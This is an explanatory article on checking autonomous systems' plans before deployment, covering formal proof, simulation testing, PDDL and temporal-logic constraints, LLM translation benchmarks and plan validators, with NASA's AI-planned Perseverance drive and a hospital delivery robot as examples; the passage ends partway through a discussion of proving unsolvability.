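# Checking an Autonomous System's Plan Before Deployment: Formal Proof and Simulation Testing

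## What a plan check is and why it is done before deployment

In a plan check, engineers compare an autonomous system's planned actions with what its user wants and forbids, before the system takes any of them. They do this for spacecraft, underwater vehicles, unmanned aircraft and pure software. They can prove mathematically that a rule holds in every behaviour of a description of the system, or they can run the system many times in simulation and examine the results. Both count as verification, which *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) informally defines as determining whether a system meets a set of requirements.

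On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove along the rim of Jezero crater on Mars, following routes that an AI had planned. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, had used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to place the waypoints, the fixed spots where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human drivers had placed them for 28 years. Mars is on average 225 million km away, too far to steer a rover live, so the route has to be planned in advance. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), Claude worked from orbital images and terrain-slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and generated a continuous path. The rover drove 210 m on the first day and 246 m on the second.

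Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and verified over 500,000 variables in its telemetry, the stream of measurements a machine sends home. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the simulation as a way to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route. The engineers also reviewed the routes and made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, the drivers split the route more precisely than Claude had because they could see the sand ripples on either side more clearly in ground-level camera images, which Claude had not seen. This seems to conflict with JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery as human planners. The caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, a map of the second drive, fits Anthropic's account better, since it credits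 the opening stretch to human drivers working from the rover's own pictures of the ground ahead.

The engineers simulated how the rover would respond to these commands, and experienced drivers judged the route, but nobody proved that the wheels would stay out of the sand in every way the drive could go. An earlier rover, Spirit, had driven into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

### The basic terms

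The map of the 10 December drive shows most of the vocabulary. The magenta line through Claude's waypoints is a *plan*, a sequence or branching structure of actions chosen before execution. The orange line, which NASA drew from data the rover sent back afterwards, shows where the rover went. It is part of a *trace*, the record of states and actions in one execution, real or simulated. The pale green boxes mark "keep-in zones", and the rover's self-driving software may pick routes only inside them. Each zone is a *constraint*, something the user requires or forbids. It is a hard constraint because the software may never break it to get a shorter path, whereas it might break a soft one.

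The self-driving software is a *policy*, a rule that picks the next action from the current situation, so its behaviour is not one fixed sequence. Perseverance's daily timetable is no longer fixed either. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that for more than two years after landing in February 2021, the rover carried out its activities at times that a ground team had fixed beforehand. Since 5 October 2023, a program called On Board Planner has adjusted the timetable as the rover works, based on current conditions and how long each activity actually takes. A checker can go through a fixed timetable from top to bottom, but a program that adjusts timetables can produce a great many, and the checker has to account for all of them.

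A *model* is a mathematical description of the actions, the system and its surroundings, against which engineers check a plan. The digital twin is an elaborate model. With a model, engineers can state exactly what it means for a plan to respect a constraint. *Goal-constrained Planning Domain Model Verification of Safety Properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) does so roughly as follows. A plan is a sequence of actions π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. Applying it to an initial state s₀ yields a sequence of states S(π) = ⟨s₀, s₁, …, sₙ⟩. The plan achieves its goal if the last state, sₙ, satisfies the goal. It satisfies a property p if the whole sequence S(π) satisfies p. A plan can therefore achieve its goal and still be unacceptable because it violates a safety constraint along the way.

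A hospital delivery robot makes a convenient small case. It stands at its dock with the battery at 60% and has the following plan.

| Action | Battery used | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from the dock to the pharmacy | 8% | 4 min |
| Load the delivery | 0% | 2 min |
| Drive from the pharmacy to the ward | 14% | 7 min |
| Return to the dock | 12% | 6 min |

The hospital requires the robot to deliver within 15 minutes, never enter the isolation corridor, and keep its battery at or above 20%. On these figures, the robot reaches the ward at minute 13 and returns to the dock with 26% of its battery left.

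### Plan, planner or whole system

Shrinah and Eder describe a typical planning system as having, besides the plan, a model of the available actions, a problem (the starting state and the goal), a planner that searches for a plan, an executive that carries the plan out, and a monitor. A check of the hospital robot's plan covers only this one delivery. It would be far more useful to check the planner, because that would show that every plan it returns is correct, and nobody would need to check the plans one by one.

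Planners are hard to verify. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) reported that nobody had yet fully verified a mainstream planner. Existing attempts had covered only certain aspects of the software, which developers often write primarily for speed, and formal work on planning algorithms had shown that even well-understood ones can produce incorrect plans. The paper calls checking finished plans the more practical and lightweight approach. It is convenient because the checker does not need to know how the plan was made. JPL's engineers, for example, could find out what the simulated rover would do at a waypoint without explaining why Claude had put it there.

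Besides checking a single plan or the planner itself, engineers can check the model of the actions that the planner uses. If they can show that the model admits no unsafe plan, any sound planner that uses it will return only safe plans. Shrinah and Eder point out that modelling errors can leave a planner with no plan, or with one that fails during execution or is dangerous. Hill and colleagues warn that checking only the plan or only the model leaves a gap where bugs can go undetected.

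The whole system includes more than the plan. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a rule that a vehicle must stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian it sees. Whether it does so depends on how it perceives the pedestrian in its sensor signals, what it then decides, and how it executes the decision. Verifying any one of these levels may be feasible, but verifying the vehicle as a whole requires reasoning across them, which is much harder. Even if the hospital robot's plan were flawless, the robot could still end up in the isolation corridor because its camera misread a door sign.

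### Two different claims

A proof can show that no behaviour of a model breaks a given constraint. *GRAVITAS* (2019), a planning framework for autonomous systems, proves three such results for an autonomous underwater vehicle on a survey mission. The planning model generates no plan in which the vehicle hits an obstacle, runs out of battery during the mission, or surfaces within three units of distance of a hostile vessel. The method was model checking, an automatic search of all behaviours of a model for one that breaks the specification (the constraints written in a formal language with an exact meaning). The results apply to every plan the framework produces because it generates plans directly from the verified model.

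Simulation can show that none of N test runs broke a constraint. How much confidence this justifies about the next run is a statistical question. Similarly, a proof about a model applies to the real machine only under certain conditions.

The difference between the claims is easiest to see with a policy. Suppose the hospital robot may reroute when something blocks its way, and its rule leads through the isolation corridor only when the lift is out of service and the main hallway is closed. Two hundred simulated runs in which these closures never coincide will all pass. An exhaustive search of a model that includes both closures checks every combination, so it will find this one and return the offending trace, called the *counterexample*. If the model leaves out hallway closures, the search will find no violation, and the resulting proof will be correct only for a hospital in which hallways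 never close.

Comparing the two claims therefore requires knowing what each is about. Leahy and colleagues note that many complex systems may be impossible to check formally, so engineers either prove properties of a simplified abstraction or run many synthetic tests on a simulation of the system in its operating environment. A proof covers every behaviour of the abstraction, which may itself omit much of the real system. A simulator can include far more physical detail than a model checker could search exhaustively, but the tests cover only a small part of what the simulator can produce.

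### Why the check comes first

The simplest reason to check a plan offline, before the system acts, is that a rejected plan does no harm. If the check finds that the hospital robot's plan would drain its battery, the hospital loses only a little computing time, and nobody has to fetch a stranded robot from a lift. Leahy and colleagues recommend simulation particularly where the system's actions could do damage in the real world. They also note that to confirm from experience that a car has fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight, its makers would have to put unverified cars on the road for a very long time.

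Checking a plan before deployment also gives engineers more time. While Perseverance is moving, its software checks for dozens of possible faults eight times a second (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023, *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020*). Such checks have to be quick and can look only at the present moment. Engineers on the ground can search through the whole plan and write another if it fails. A runtime monitor (a program that checks constraints or assumptions while the system acts) can detect that a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as they should, to use an example from Leahy and colleagues, but it cannot by itself decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future or stop altogether.

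When an offline check fails, it often shows what to repair. Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, tried to prove that a satellite's decision-making program would, under suitable conditions, always return the satellite to its path. The attempt failed and exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move to a new position arrived while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line, and the program tried to reach two places at once. A human tester would have found this bug only by thinking to send that request at that moment. Designers still need to judge which counterexamples to act on. Shrinah and Eder show that a model checker can return action sequences that no sound planner would choose, because they do not lead to the goal. Changing the system to prevent these sequences may block behaviour that it needs.

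The last advantage is that other people can inspect the result and run the check again, because the plan, the model and the constraints are all on file. Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a negotiation in which an applicant offers a legal authority evidence that the relevant safety requirements have had proper attention. They translated three requirements from the British Rules of the Air into logic, including the rule that an aircraft approaching another head-on must turn right, and checked a program for controlling an unmanned aircraft against them. They observe that safety cases for ordinary aircraft are usually written on the simple assumption that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe. When a program is in control, inspectors can examine its choices in detail.

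### The price of checking early

All these advantages come from checking before the event, which means the check relies on a prediction. Fisher and colleagues state that nobody can ever have a precise model of the real world, so nobody can say for certain what effect an action will have. They therefore limit their guarantees to the system's decisions and exclude its overall effects. They verify that the program never chooses an option it believes to be unsafe, but its beliefs may be false. The model also omits what Leahy and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", features of the environment that no one anticipated at design time.

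Perseverance has had this problem more than once. In 2022 its drivers planned a 200 m drive, but the rover stopped after 20 m because its wheels were slipping by 65.5% on a sandy ripple, above the drivers' limit of 60%. The prediction was wrong even though the rover had crossed the same spot four months earlier with much less slip, and Verma and colleagues call the result surprising. The rover got across two attempts later, with looser limits.

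The climb out of the crater in autumn 2024 went wrong on a larger scale. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that the team first judged one slope easy to cross because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had handled before. The soil was far looser than expected, and many drives ended in faults before the drivers found a firmer way up along the northern side, where rocks showed through.

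Overly pessimistic limits can also cause problems. The rover's autonomous driving software originally refused any slope above 16 degrees, a limit that engineers had taken from the worst performance of a test rover in pure sand. According to Maimone and colleagues, this limit did not hinder the rover much on the crater floor. But for two months in the spring of 2024, the rover could not drive autonomously because the ground was too steep for the limit or too rocky.

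In the slip cases, an on-board check stopped the wheels after the forecast made on the ground had failed. But the on-board checks also depend partly on forecasts, because before each drive the team adjusts the limits on the rover's tilt, heading and suspension angles based on the terrain and the results of simulating the drive.

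## Turning what the user wants into constraints a machine can check

The hospital gave its robot three rules in English, and they are ambiguous. "Deliver within 15 minutes" could mean that the robot must reach the ward by then, or that a nurse must have the medicine by then. Someone has to settle such questions before the rules can become a specification. In this example, a delivery counts as complete once the robot is at the ward with its load on board, because the nurses unload it themselves.

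### Kinds of constraint

A *goal* applies only to the last state of a plan, while a *condition on every state* must hold throughout. The hospital's battery rule is a condition on every state, so a robot whose charge fell to 15% in a lift would have broken it even if the dock then recharged it to 30%. The rule is also a *resource limit*, because it bounds a quantity that actions use up. The delivery rule is a *deadline*. An *ordering* constraint requires one action to come before another, such as loading at the pharmacy before going to the ward.

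Any of these can be a hard constraint, which the plan must satisfy. A *preference* is a soft constraint. For example, the hospital might want the robot to avoid the main hallway during visiting hours but allow it to go that way if the delivery would otherwise be late.

### Goals and trajectory constraints in PDDL

Many planning programs read tasks written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each task has two files. The domain file describes the actions, the conditions each one needs and its effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a state s as the set of facts that are true in it and the goal g as another set of facts, and s is a goal state if it contains every fact in g (g ⊆ s). Facts outside g may be true or false in a goal state.

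Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long extended the language in 2005 with trajectory constraints, which cover the states before the end. In this version, PDDL3, (always p) requires p to hold in every state, and (sometime p) requires it to hold in at least one. (within t p) requires p to hold in some state no later than time t, and (sometime-before p q) requires q to have held in an earlier state whenever p holds. A writer can also label a constraint as a preference and assign a cost to violating it, which the planner weighs against other costs.

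Another method is to build the rule into the actions. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) bans stacking one particular block on another by adding a "do not stack" fact for that pair and allowing the stacking action only when that fact is absent. No executable plan can then break the ban, but anyone reviewing the specification has to look for it among the action definitions.

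### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses rules about the order of events with a few operators. Logicians first defined it for traces that never end. Since a plan does end, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of methods for checking language-model agents, adopt the version for finite traces. For a trace s₀, …, sₙ, the operators have these meanings at position i:

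- G p ("always"): p holds at every position from i to n.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds at some position from i to n.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some position j from i to n, and p holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
- X p ("next"): there is a position i + 1, and p holds there.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. These definitions can be stricter than the English they replace. Huang and colleagues, for instance, give a language model a sample translation in which the instruction to visit the bathroom before the bedroom becomes (¬bedroom) U bathroom, where ¬ means "not". Because "until" requires its second part to come true, a plan that enters neither room violates the formula, although most people would say it follows the instruction. Adding "or G ¬bedroom" to the formula allows such a plan.

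LTL has no clock. It can count steps, but the robot's steps last between two and seven minutes, so a 15-minute deadline does not correspond to any number of them. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to the operators and allows comparisons between numbers. F[0,15] p means that p holds at some moment in the next 15 minutes. The hospital's rules then look like this, with ∧ for "and":

| Rule | PDDL3 | Temporal logic |
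|---|---|---|
| Deliver within 15 minutes | (within 15 (and (at-ward) (loaded))) | F[0,15] (at_ward ∧ loaded) |
| Never enter the isolation corridor | (always (not (in-isolation))) | G ¬in_isolation |
| Keep the battery at or above 20% | (always (>= (battery) 20)) | G (battery ≥ 20) |

### By how much a plan passes

STL also assigns each trace a robustness value, written ρ. For a comparison such as battery ≥ 20, ρ at time t is battery(t) − 20. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value over its interval, and F takes the largest. For p U q, each moment at which q might come true gets a score, which is the smaller of q's value then and p's lowest value before then, and ρ is the largest of these scores.

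In the nominal plan, the robot's battery stands at 60% at the dock, 52% at the pharmacy both before and after loading, 38% at the ward and 26% back at the dock. Subtracting 20 gives 40, 32, 32, 18 and 6. The rule uses G, so its robustness value is the smallest of these:

ρ = 26 − 20 = 6 percentage points.

A positive value means the trace satisfies the rule, and a negative value means the trace breaks it. A value of zero doesn't show which, so a battery at exactly 20% has to be checked separately. The size of the value shows the margin for error. Here, the rule still holds as long as the real charge stays within 6 points of the predicted charge. The plan uses 34 points, so the robot could use about 17% more than predicted. Programs that search simulations for failures use this value to guide the search.

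The formula gives no margin in minutes for the deadline, because "at the ward" and "loaded" are either true or false. Engineers can compute that margin separately, as 15 − 13 = 2 minutes. They have to rescale such margins before combining them, because taking the smaller of 6 points and 2 minutes would be meaningless.

### How well language models translate

Few hospital managers will write such formulas, and language models seem a natural substitute, but Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL kept their meaning. Those figures are the scores of two models tested in *Planetarium*. GPT-4o scored 24.8% without any examples. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 34.2% after Zuo and colleagues had trained it further on the benchmark's own data. They also tested o1-mini and two smaller Gemma models. GPT-4o's 24.8% was not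 the lowest score, since all three Gemma models did worse without the extra training.

The benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions with correct PDDL problems about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The same goal can be written in many ways, so the grading program turns the model's problem and the correct one into graphs of objects and facts instead of comparing their text. It adds whatever necessarily follows from each goal, then looks for a matching of objects that makes the graphs identical. A planner could solve 94.4% of the problems GPT-4o wrote, but about 70% of all its problems were solvable and still wrong. Some of these errors were in notation. The models kept adding object types that the block and ball domains do not have, and scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this.

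Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave three models about 60 *Planetarium* problems each. Each model had up to three attempts, with error reports from a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a language-model critic in between. The researchers also tried 60 problems in PDDL 2.1, which has time and numbers. These are their results without worked examples:

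| Model | *Planetarium*, correct at first attempt | *Planetarium*, correct after repair | PDDL 2.1, same structure as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.3% | 26.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 93.2% | 6.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% | 25.0% |

The small model's score shows that the sample was not unusually easy, so most of the gain since 2024 must come from the models. The low scores in the last column come from a much stricter test, which requires the same objects, starting facts, goal and quantity to optimise as in the reference file and allows only names to differ. A different encoding can be just as faithful, so these scores do not establish how many translations were wrong. This matters for the hospital because two of its three rules involve a time or a number.

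The critic did not reliably distinguish faithful translations from unfaithful ones either. Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 outputs by hand and agreed with the critic on only 13. It had accepted three unfaithful translations and rejected eight faithful ones.

People also ask for things that a given model of the world cannot express. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informal goals from employees of a video game testing company. Most of the goals were written by people who had never used PDDL. Half could not be translated in the domain provided, and for those the right answer was to explain why. Six LLMs from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the requests that could not be translated. For a safety rule, this error is worse than wrongly refusing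 to translate a goal, because a refusal at least tells the user that something is missing.

### What one added sentence does

These tests mostly concern goals and starting states. Huang and colleagues studied what happens when a user adds a constraint. They wrote 100 constraints for a block-stacking domain and 100 for one in which an agent searches a house for a coin, and paired each with one problem. The constraints average about 16 words and change the starting state, the goal, the permitted actions or the permitted states. One requires whoever moves the red block to move the yellow block straight after. The models wrote either a plan or a formal description from which a solver derived one. A validator then ran the plan against a correct, hand-written formal description.

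Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model tested, solved 98% of the block problems without constraints and 59% with them when it planned directly. When it wrote PDDL instead, adding constraints lowered its score from 97% to 60%. The score with constraints rose to 74% if it first described the problem without the constraint and then edited the constraint in. On the coin problems, using temporal logic, its score fell from 97% to 36% when constraints were added. On problems with 50 blocks, its PDDL score fell to 29%.

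These percentages count correct plans, so they measure translation only indirectly. A wrong description could yield a good plan by chance, although the researchers found no such case in the 20 samples they checked. The task was also harder than in *Planetarium*, because the models had to write the actions as well as the problem. Still, a plan check needs constraints, and a near-perfect score on plain goals is little evidence of how well a model translates them.

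### Letting users write and correct the rules

The user is the obvious person to check a translation of their request that may be wrong. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which GPT-4 proposes a plan and a model checker compares it with the user's rules. In the paper's example, a counsellor must escort three relatives to a therapy room, one at a time, without leaving either of two quarrelling pairs alone together. As in the old river-crossing puzzle, the solution requires bringing one person back. The system extracts the rules, shows them to the user in English for correction and provides a slider for the strictness of each. It reports any violation to both the user and the language model, which then tries again.

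The researchers tested the system with 12 people, removing different features to see what each contributed. Participants rated the quality of the plans, their own control and the system's transparency higher with model checking. The sliders worked less well. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reports that users struggled to choose a number and to tell what it did.

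U-Define replaces the sliders with two categories, hard and soft constraints. A language model translates the hard constraints into temporal logic, and a model checker tests the plan against them. Another language model judges the soft ones, giving up to five stars and an explanation. Twelve everyday users each planned a trip to Venice, a wedding or a dinner party under four conditions: with both kinds of constraint, with soft ones only, with hard ones only and with neither. They rated the full system higher than the version with neither for performance (p = 0.0037), usefulness (p = 0.0003) and satisfaction (p = 0.0052), and they needed fewer rounds of fixing constraints. They also found it more useful and satisfying than the version with only hard constraints, where each check took about three minutes.

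Only the comparison with soft constraints alone isolates the effect of the formal check, and the ratings in that comparison did not differ significantly. With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on ratings. Users needed fewer rounds of fixing with the full system, which is some evidence that the model checker saved them work. Neither the ratings nor the number of rounds measures how many of the final plans were correct.

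Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grant accountant, then used U-Define for planning tasks from their own jobs. They relied much more on hard constraints and often left the soft ones blank, because their work mostly involved budgets, deadlines and regulations.

Six of the everyday users were frustrated when the system misread a hard rule or missed a violation of one. The paper's 83.12% "accuracy" for translation into temporal logic is the average character similarity between the machine's formula and a human's, over 36 rules. This is a poor measure of meaning. Deleting one character from G ¬in_isolation, which bars the robot from the isolation corridor, gives G in_isolation, which requires it to stay there.

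### Testing a specification before relying on it

Dantas and colleagues point out that a model checker given a wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan. The specification therefore needs its own tests, most of which take only minutes.

The first check is to ask a solver for one trace that satisfies every constraint. If there is none, the constraints contradict each other or the model cannot meet them. If the hospital had required at least 40% battery at all times, no version of this trip would meet the requirement, because the robot reaches the ward with 38%. In one problem from Huang and colleagues, the goal is a stack of blocks, but a constraint forbids any stack higher than one block, so the correct answer is that no plan exists.

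The next step is to ask for a trace that breaks each rule. A rule that no trace can break is useless, and the hospital's second rule could be one. The plan's states place the robot at the dock, the pharmacy and the ward, and each drive between them is a single action. If the model does not record which corridors a drive passes through, in_isolation is never true and G ¬in_isolation passes every route, including one through the isolation corridor. A wrong name for a fact can cause the same problem, and in U-Define's evaluation 13 of the 36 translated rules contained one. If the software treats unknown facts as false, a wrong name inside G ¬ makes the rule pass every time, which is harder to notice than a wrong name inside F, which makes the rule fail every time.

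Next, write down a few traces whose right verdict is obvious, some good and some bad, and run the formula on them. Suppose a translator had rendered the delivery rule as F[0,15] at_ward:

| Trace | Right verdict | F[0,15] at_ward | F[0,15] (at_ward ∧ loaded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan as written, at the ward in minute 13 | accept | accept | accept |
| Two-minute wait for the lift, at the ward in minute 15 | accept | accept | accept |
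| Three-minute wait for the lift, at the ward in minute 16 | reject | reject | reject |
| No loading stop, at the ward in minute 11 | reject | **accept** | reject |

The shorter formula gives the correct result except when the robot arrives empty. That plan even scores better, because skipping the two minutes of loading lets the robot beat the deadline by four minutes instead of two. Real translators make this mistake. One of U-Define's test rules required giving the cook a snack during cooking. The correct formula was F (cooking_active ∧ snack_given), but U-Define produced F snack_given, which a snack after dinner would satisfy.

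A final check is to match each clause of the request to the part of the formula that expresses it. In the snack rule, this would have shown that "during cooking" had no counterpart. Checking in the other direction also helps, because a part of the formula that matches nothing in the request may forbid good plans. U-Define translates each formula back into English for the user to approve, so people who cannot read logic can make this comparison too. They still have to notice when a phrase is missing from a sentence that otherwise sounds right.

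### Constraints that nobody states

All these tests compare the formula with the request, but the request may be incomplete. The hospital never asked for the robot to come back. A plan that ends at the ward satisfies all three rules, and its battery robustness is 18 points instead of 6, so a planner that maximises robustness would leave the robot at the ward. The hospital also didn't mention keeping fire doors clear or bringing the medicine to the right patient's ward. Staff would expect a human porter to do these things without being told.

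A translation benchmark cannot detect such gaps, because its reference answer contains only what the description contains. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions are fairly formal, and they leave vague requests and common-sense inference to future work. Some missing rules are already written down, such as the Rules of the Air for aircraft, and engineers can add them to every specification in that field. People notice other missing rules only when they see a plan they dislike. In the U-Define study, five of the 12 everyday users turned a preference into a hard rule after seeing a plan that violated it. The hospital could find missing rules the same way, by having a planner produce several different plans that satisfy the specification and asking a nurse which she would refuse.

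## Checking one fixed plan against a model of its actions

Once the constraints are in a formal language, a program can check a finished plan by stepping through it in the model. This is plan validation, and the program that does it is a validator. The basic procedure is short:

1. Read the initial state and test the constraints on it.
2. Take the next action and test its preconditions, the conditions that must hold before it can start. If one fails, reject the plan.
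3. Apply the action's effects to get the next state.
4. Test the constraints on that state. If it breaks one that must always hold, reject the plan.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no actions remain. Then test the goal, and any constraint that depends on the whole trace, such as a deadline.

Suppose the hospital has noticed that it never asked for its robot back, and has made "at the dock" the goal. Suppose also that the model now lists the corridors each drive uses, so that the rule about the isolation corridor can actually fail. The validator then produces this trace:

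| Action | Precondition | Minute at end | Place at end | Battery at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (initial state) | | 0 | dock | 60% |
| Drive to the pharmacy | at the dock | 4 | pharmacy | 52% |
| Load the delivery | at the pharmacy | 6 | pharmacy | 52% |
| Drive to the ward | at the pharmacy | 13 | ward | 38% |
| Return to the dock | at the ward | 19 | dock | 26% |

Every precondition holds, no drive uses the isolation corridor, and the robot finishes at its dock. The delivery at minute 13 and the final charge of 26% are within the limits, so the plan passes. If loading had come first, the validator would have rejected the plan immediately, because the robot would still have been at the dock.

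### Why checking is cheaper than planning

A validator handles each action once, so a plan twice as long takes roughly twice the work. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* proves, for one planning language, that checking a given sequence of state changes takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

A planner has to find a sequence of actions before the validator can check it. If the robot can choose among four actions at each step, there are 4²⁰ sequences of 20 actions, or about 1.1 trillion, and the validator follows only one of them. Good planners avoid examining most of the others, but no known method does this for every problem. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (2011) shows that even for simple planning languages, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete,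 which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Checking a plan takes little computation relative to its length, but the plan can be very long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes a few lines to describe, yet its shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and a validator has to check every one.

### Durations, overlaps and continuous change

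The hospital robot does one thing at a time, and the table subtracts the energy for each drive all at once. Many plans involve overlapping actions or continuous change. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the validator they built for the third International Planning Competition, where it checked several thousand plans. They then extended it to handle continuous change. The hospital's rules are written in PDDL3. VAL also supports this language, according to King's College London's *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*.

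An action with a duration can have conditions at its start and end, and an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in between. VAL splits each such action into two instantaneous ones, a start and an end, and places them on a single timeline with all the other actions. It then steps through the timeline as before, but also tests the invariant after every change that happens while the action is running. Suppose the robot takes half a minute to enter a lift and the door has to stay open throughout. If another action closes and reopens the door in that time, the start and end conditions both hold, but the invariant fails and VAL rejects the plan.

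Two changes can also happen at the same moment. VAL accepts this only if they do not interfere, because the plan does not specify which comes first. They interfere if one alters a fact the other depends on, or if one makes a fact true and the other makes it false.

For a quantity such as battery charge, the model can give a rate of change instead of a single change. If several actions affect the same quantity at once, VAL adds up their rates. It then works out the quantity as a function of time between one event and the next, and tests invariants over the whole interval. If the function is a straight line, testing both ends is enough, but a curve can satisfy an invariant at both ends and violate it in between. Howey and colleagues give the example t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for t between 0 and 3, where the expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at t = 1. VAL therefore has to find where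 such expressions cross zero.

This is hard in general, and so is solving the equations that produce the curves. In 2004 VAL could handle polynomials and some exponential functions, and its developers were trying out numerical methods for other functions. They needed these methods for the Mars lander Beagle 2, whose battery charged from solar panels while activities drained it. In one plan the charge fell too low early on, when the activities used more power than the panels supplied. VAL reports when such a violation occurs and which conditions would have to change. A human planner decides how to change them, unless there is only one obvious repair.

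*PPS* (Scala, Percassi and Vallati, 2026) presents a newer validator that avoids the equations. The tool is for PDDL+, a version of the language with processes and events that the plan does not control. It simulates the plan in fixed time steps, one unit long unless the user chooses otherwise. The method is simple and handles complicated dynamics, but it misses anything that happens between two steps. With steps of 1.5, a program would evaluate the expression above at 0, 1.5 and 3 and get a positive number each time. Rerunning the check with a smaller step is an easy way to look for such misses.

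### Why two validators can disagree

VAL and PPS can give different results for the same plan because their developers chose different definitions of time. Other disagreements arise because the planning language leaves some details unspecified.

PDDL's "either" types let a modeller declare an object to be "either a robot or a trolley" and write an action that requires "either a robot or a cleaner". Under the reading that Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) adopt in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, an object qualifies only if the action accepts every type it might have. This object does not qualify, because it might be a trolley. A validator that required only one matching type would accept it.

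Small gaps in timing cause a similar problem. Suppose a lift door finishes opening at minute 8 and the robot starts to enter 0.005 minutes later. VAL treats events as simultaneous if they are closer together than a tolerance set by the user. It rejects this plan at a tolerance of 0.01, because opening the door changes a fact that entering needs, but accepts it at 0.001. Abdulaziz and Koller's definition has no tolerance and accepts any gap above zero.

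Howey and colleagues observe that few people read a language's written definition in full detail, though a precise one ought to settle such questions. They recommend a shared validator that anyone can use to try out small plans and see what the language means. They add that even a planner with a soundness proof may be inconsistent with other planners, since the proof relies on the planner's developers' own reading of the language. However, any bugs in a shared validator also become part of the standard.

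### Validators with a proof of correctness

Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) found bugs in VAL while building their own validator for plans without durations, which they describe in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*. They worked in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing definitions and proofs, with a small core that checks every logical step. They first defined a valid plan mathematically, without regard to speed. Then they wrote an efficient checker and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well-formed and the plan meets the definition.

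On problems from past planning competitions, VAL crashed 111 times. Abdulaziz and Lammich also constructed cases where VAL accepted incorrect plans because it confused facts such as (P OA OB) and (P O AOB), which look the same without the spaces. VAL sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action with no preconditions. INVAL, a slower validator whose developer had tried to follow the definition of PDDL closely, never finished on problems with circular types. The large, realistic set of competition problems had revealed the crashes but none of these other bugs. The verified validator ran about as fast as VAL on most of the problems.

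Abdulaziz and Koller extended the approach to actions with durations. Their program places the start and end of each action on a timeline and tests the invariant midway between each pair of neighbouring events. One test per gap is enough because facts change only at events. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that the program returns "valid Plan" if and only if the plan is valid under their definition.

They then compared the verified validator with VAL on plans that two planners had produced for problems from the 2014 competition. The two validators agreed every time, so the comparison exposed no new errors in VAL. The verified one was always slower but never took more than a second.

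The proof does not cover the parser, which reads the files. The validator also handles only true-or-false facts and durations, so it could confirm that the hospital robot's actions are possible in the given order and end at the dock, but it could not check the battery rule.

Two projects use Lean, another program for checking proofs. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) includes a plan checker and a theorem that any plan the checker accepts solves the original PDDL problem. In *LeanPlan* (2026), the proof covers the planner's search itself, so every plan the search returns is guaranteed to lead from the initial state to the goal. If the search runs out of options, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan, not that none exists.

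### Proving that no plan exists

The difference affects what the hospital should do when its planner returns nothing. The planner may have run out of time or have a bug, in which case the hospital should try again or use another planner. If the task is impossible, the hospital has to relax a rule or buy a bigger battery. A person can see that a 40% minimum charge rules out the trip when there is one robot and one route, but not when ten robots share two lifts and three chargers.

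A plan is its own evidence, since anyone can step through it. Evidence that no plan exists has to deal with every possible plan, and Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, explain that it can be exponentially long in the worst case. Their system produces such evidence in three stages:

1. A verified program translates the planning problem into a network of timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks that limit when the system may move between them. Wang and Abdulaziz proved that if a valid plan exists, the network can reach a certain goal state.
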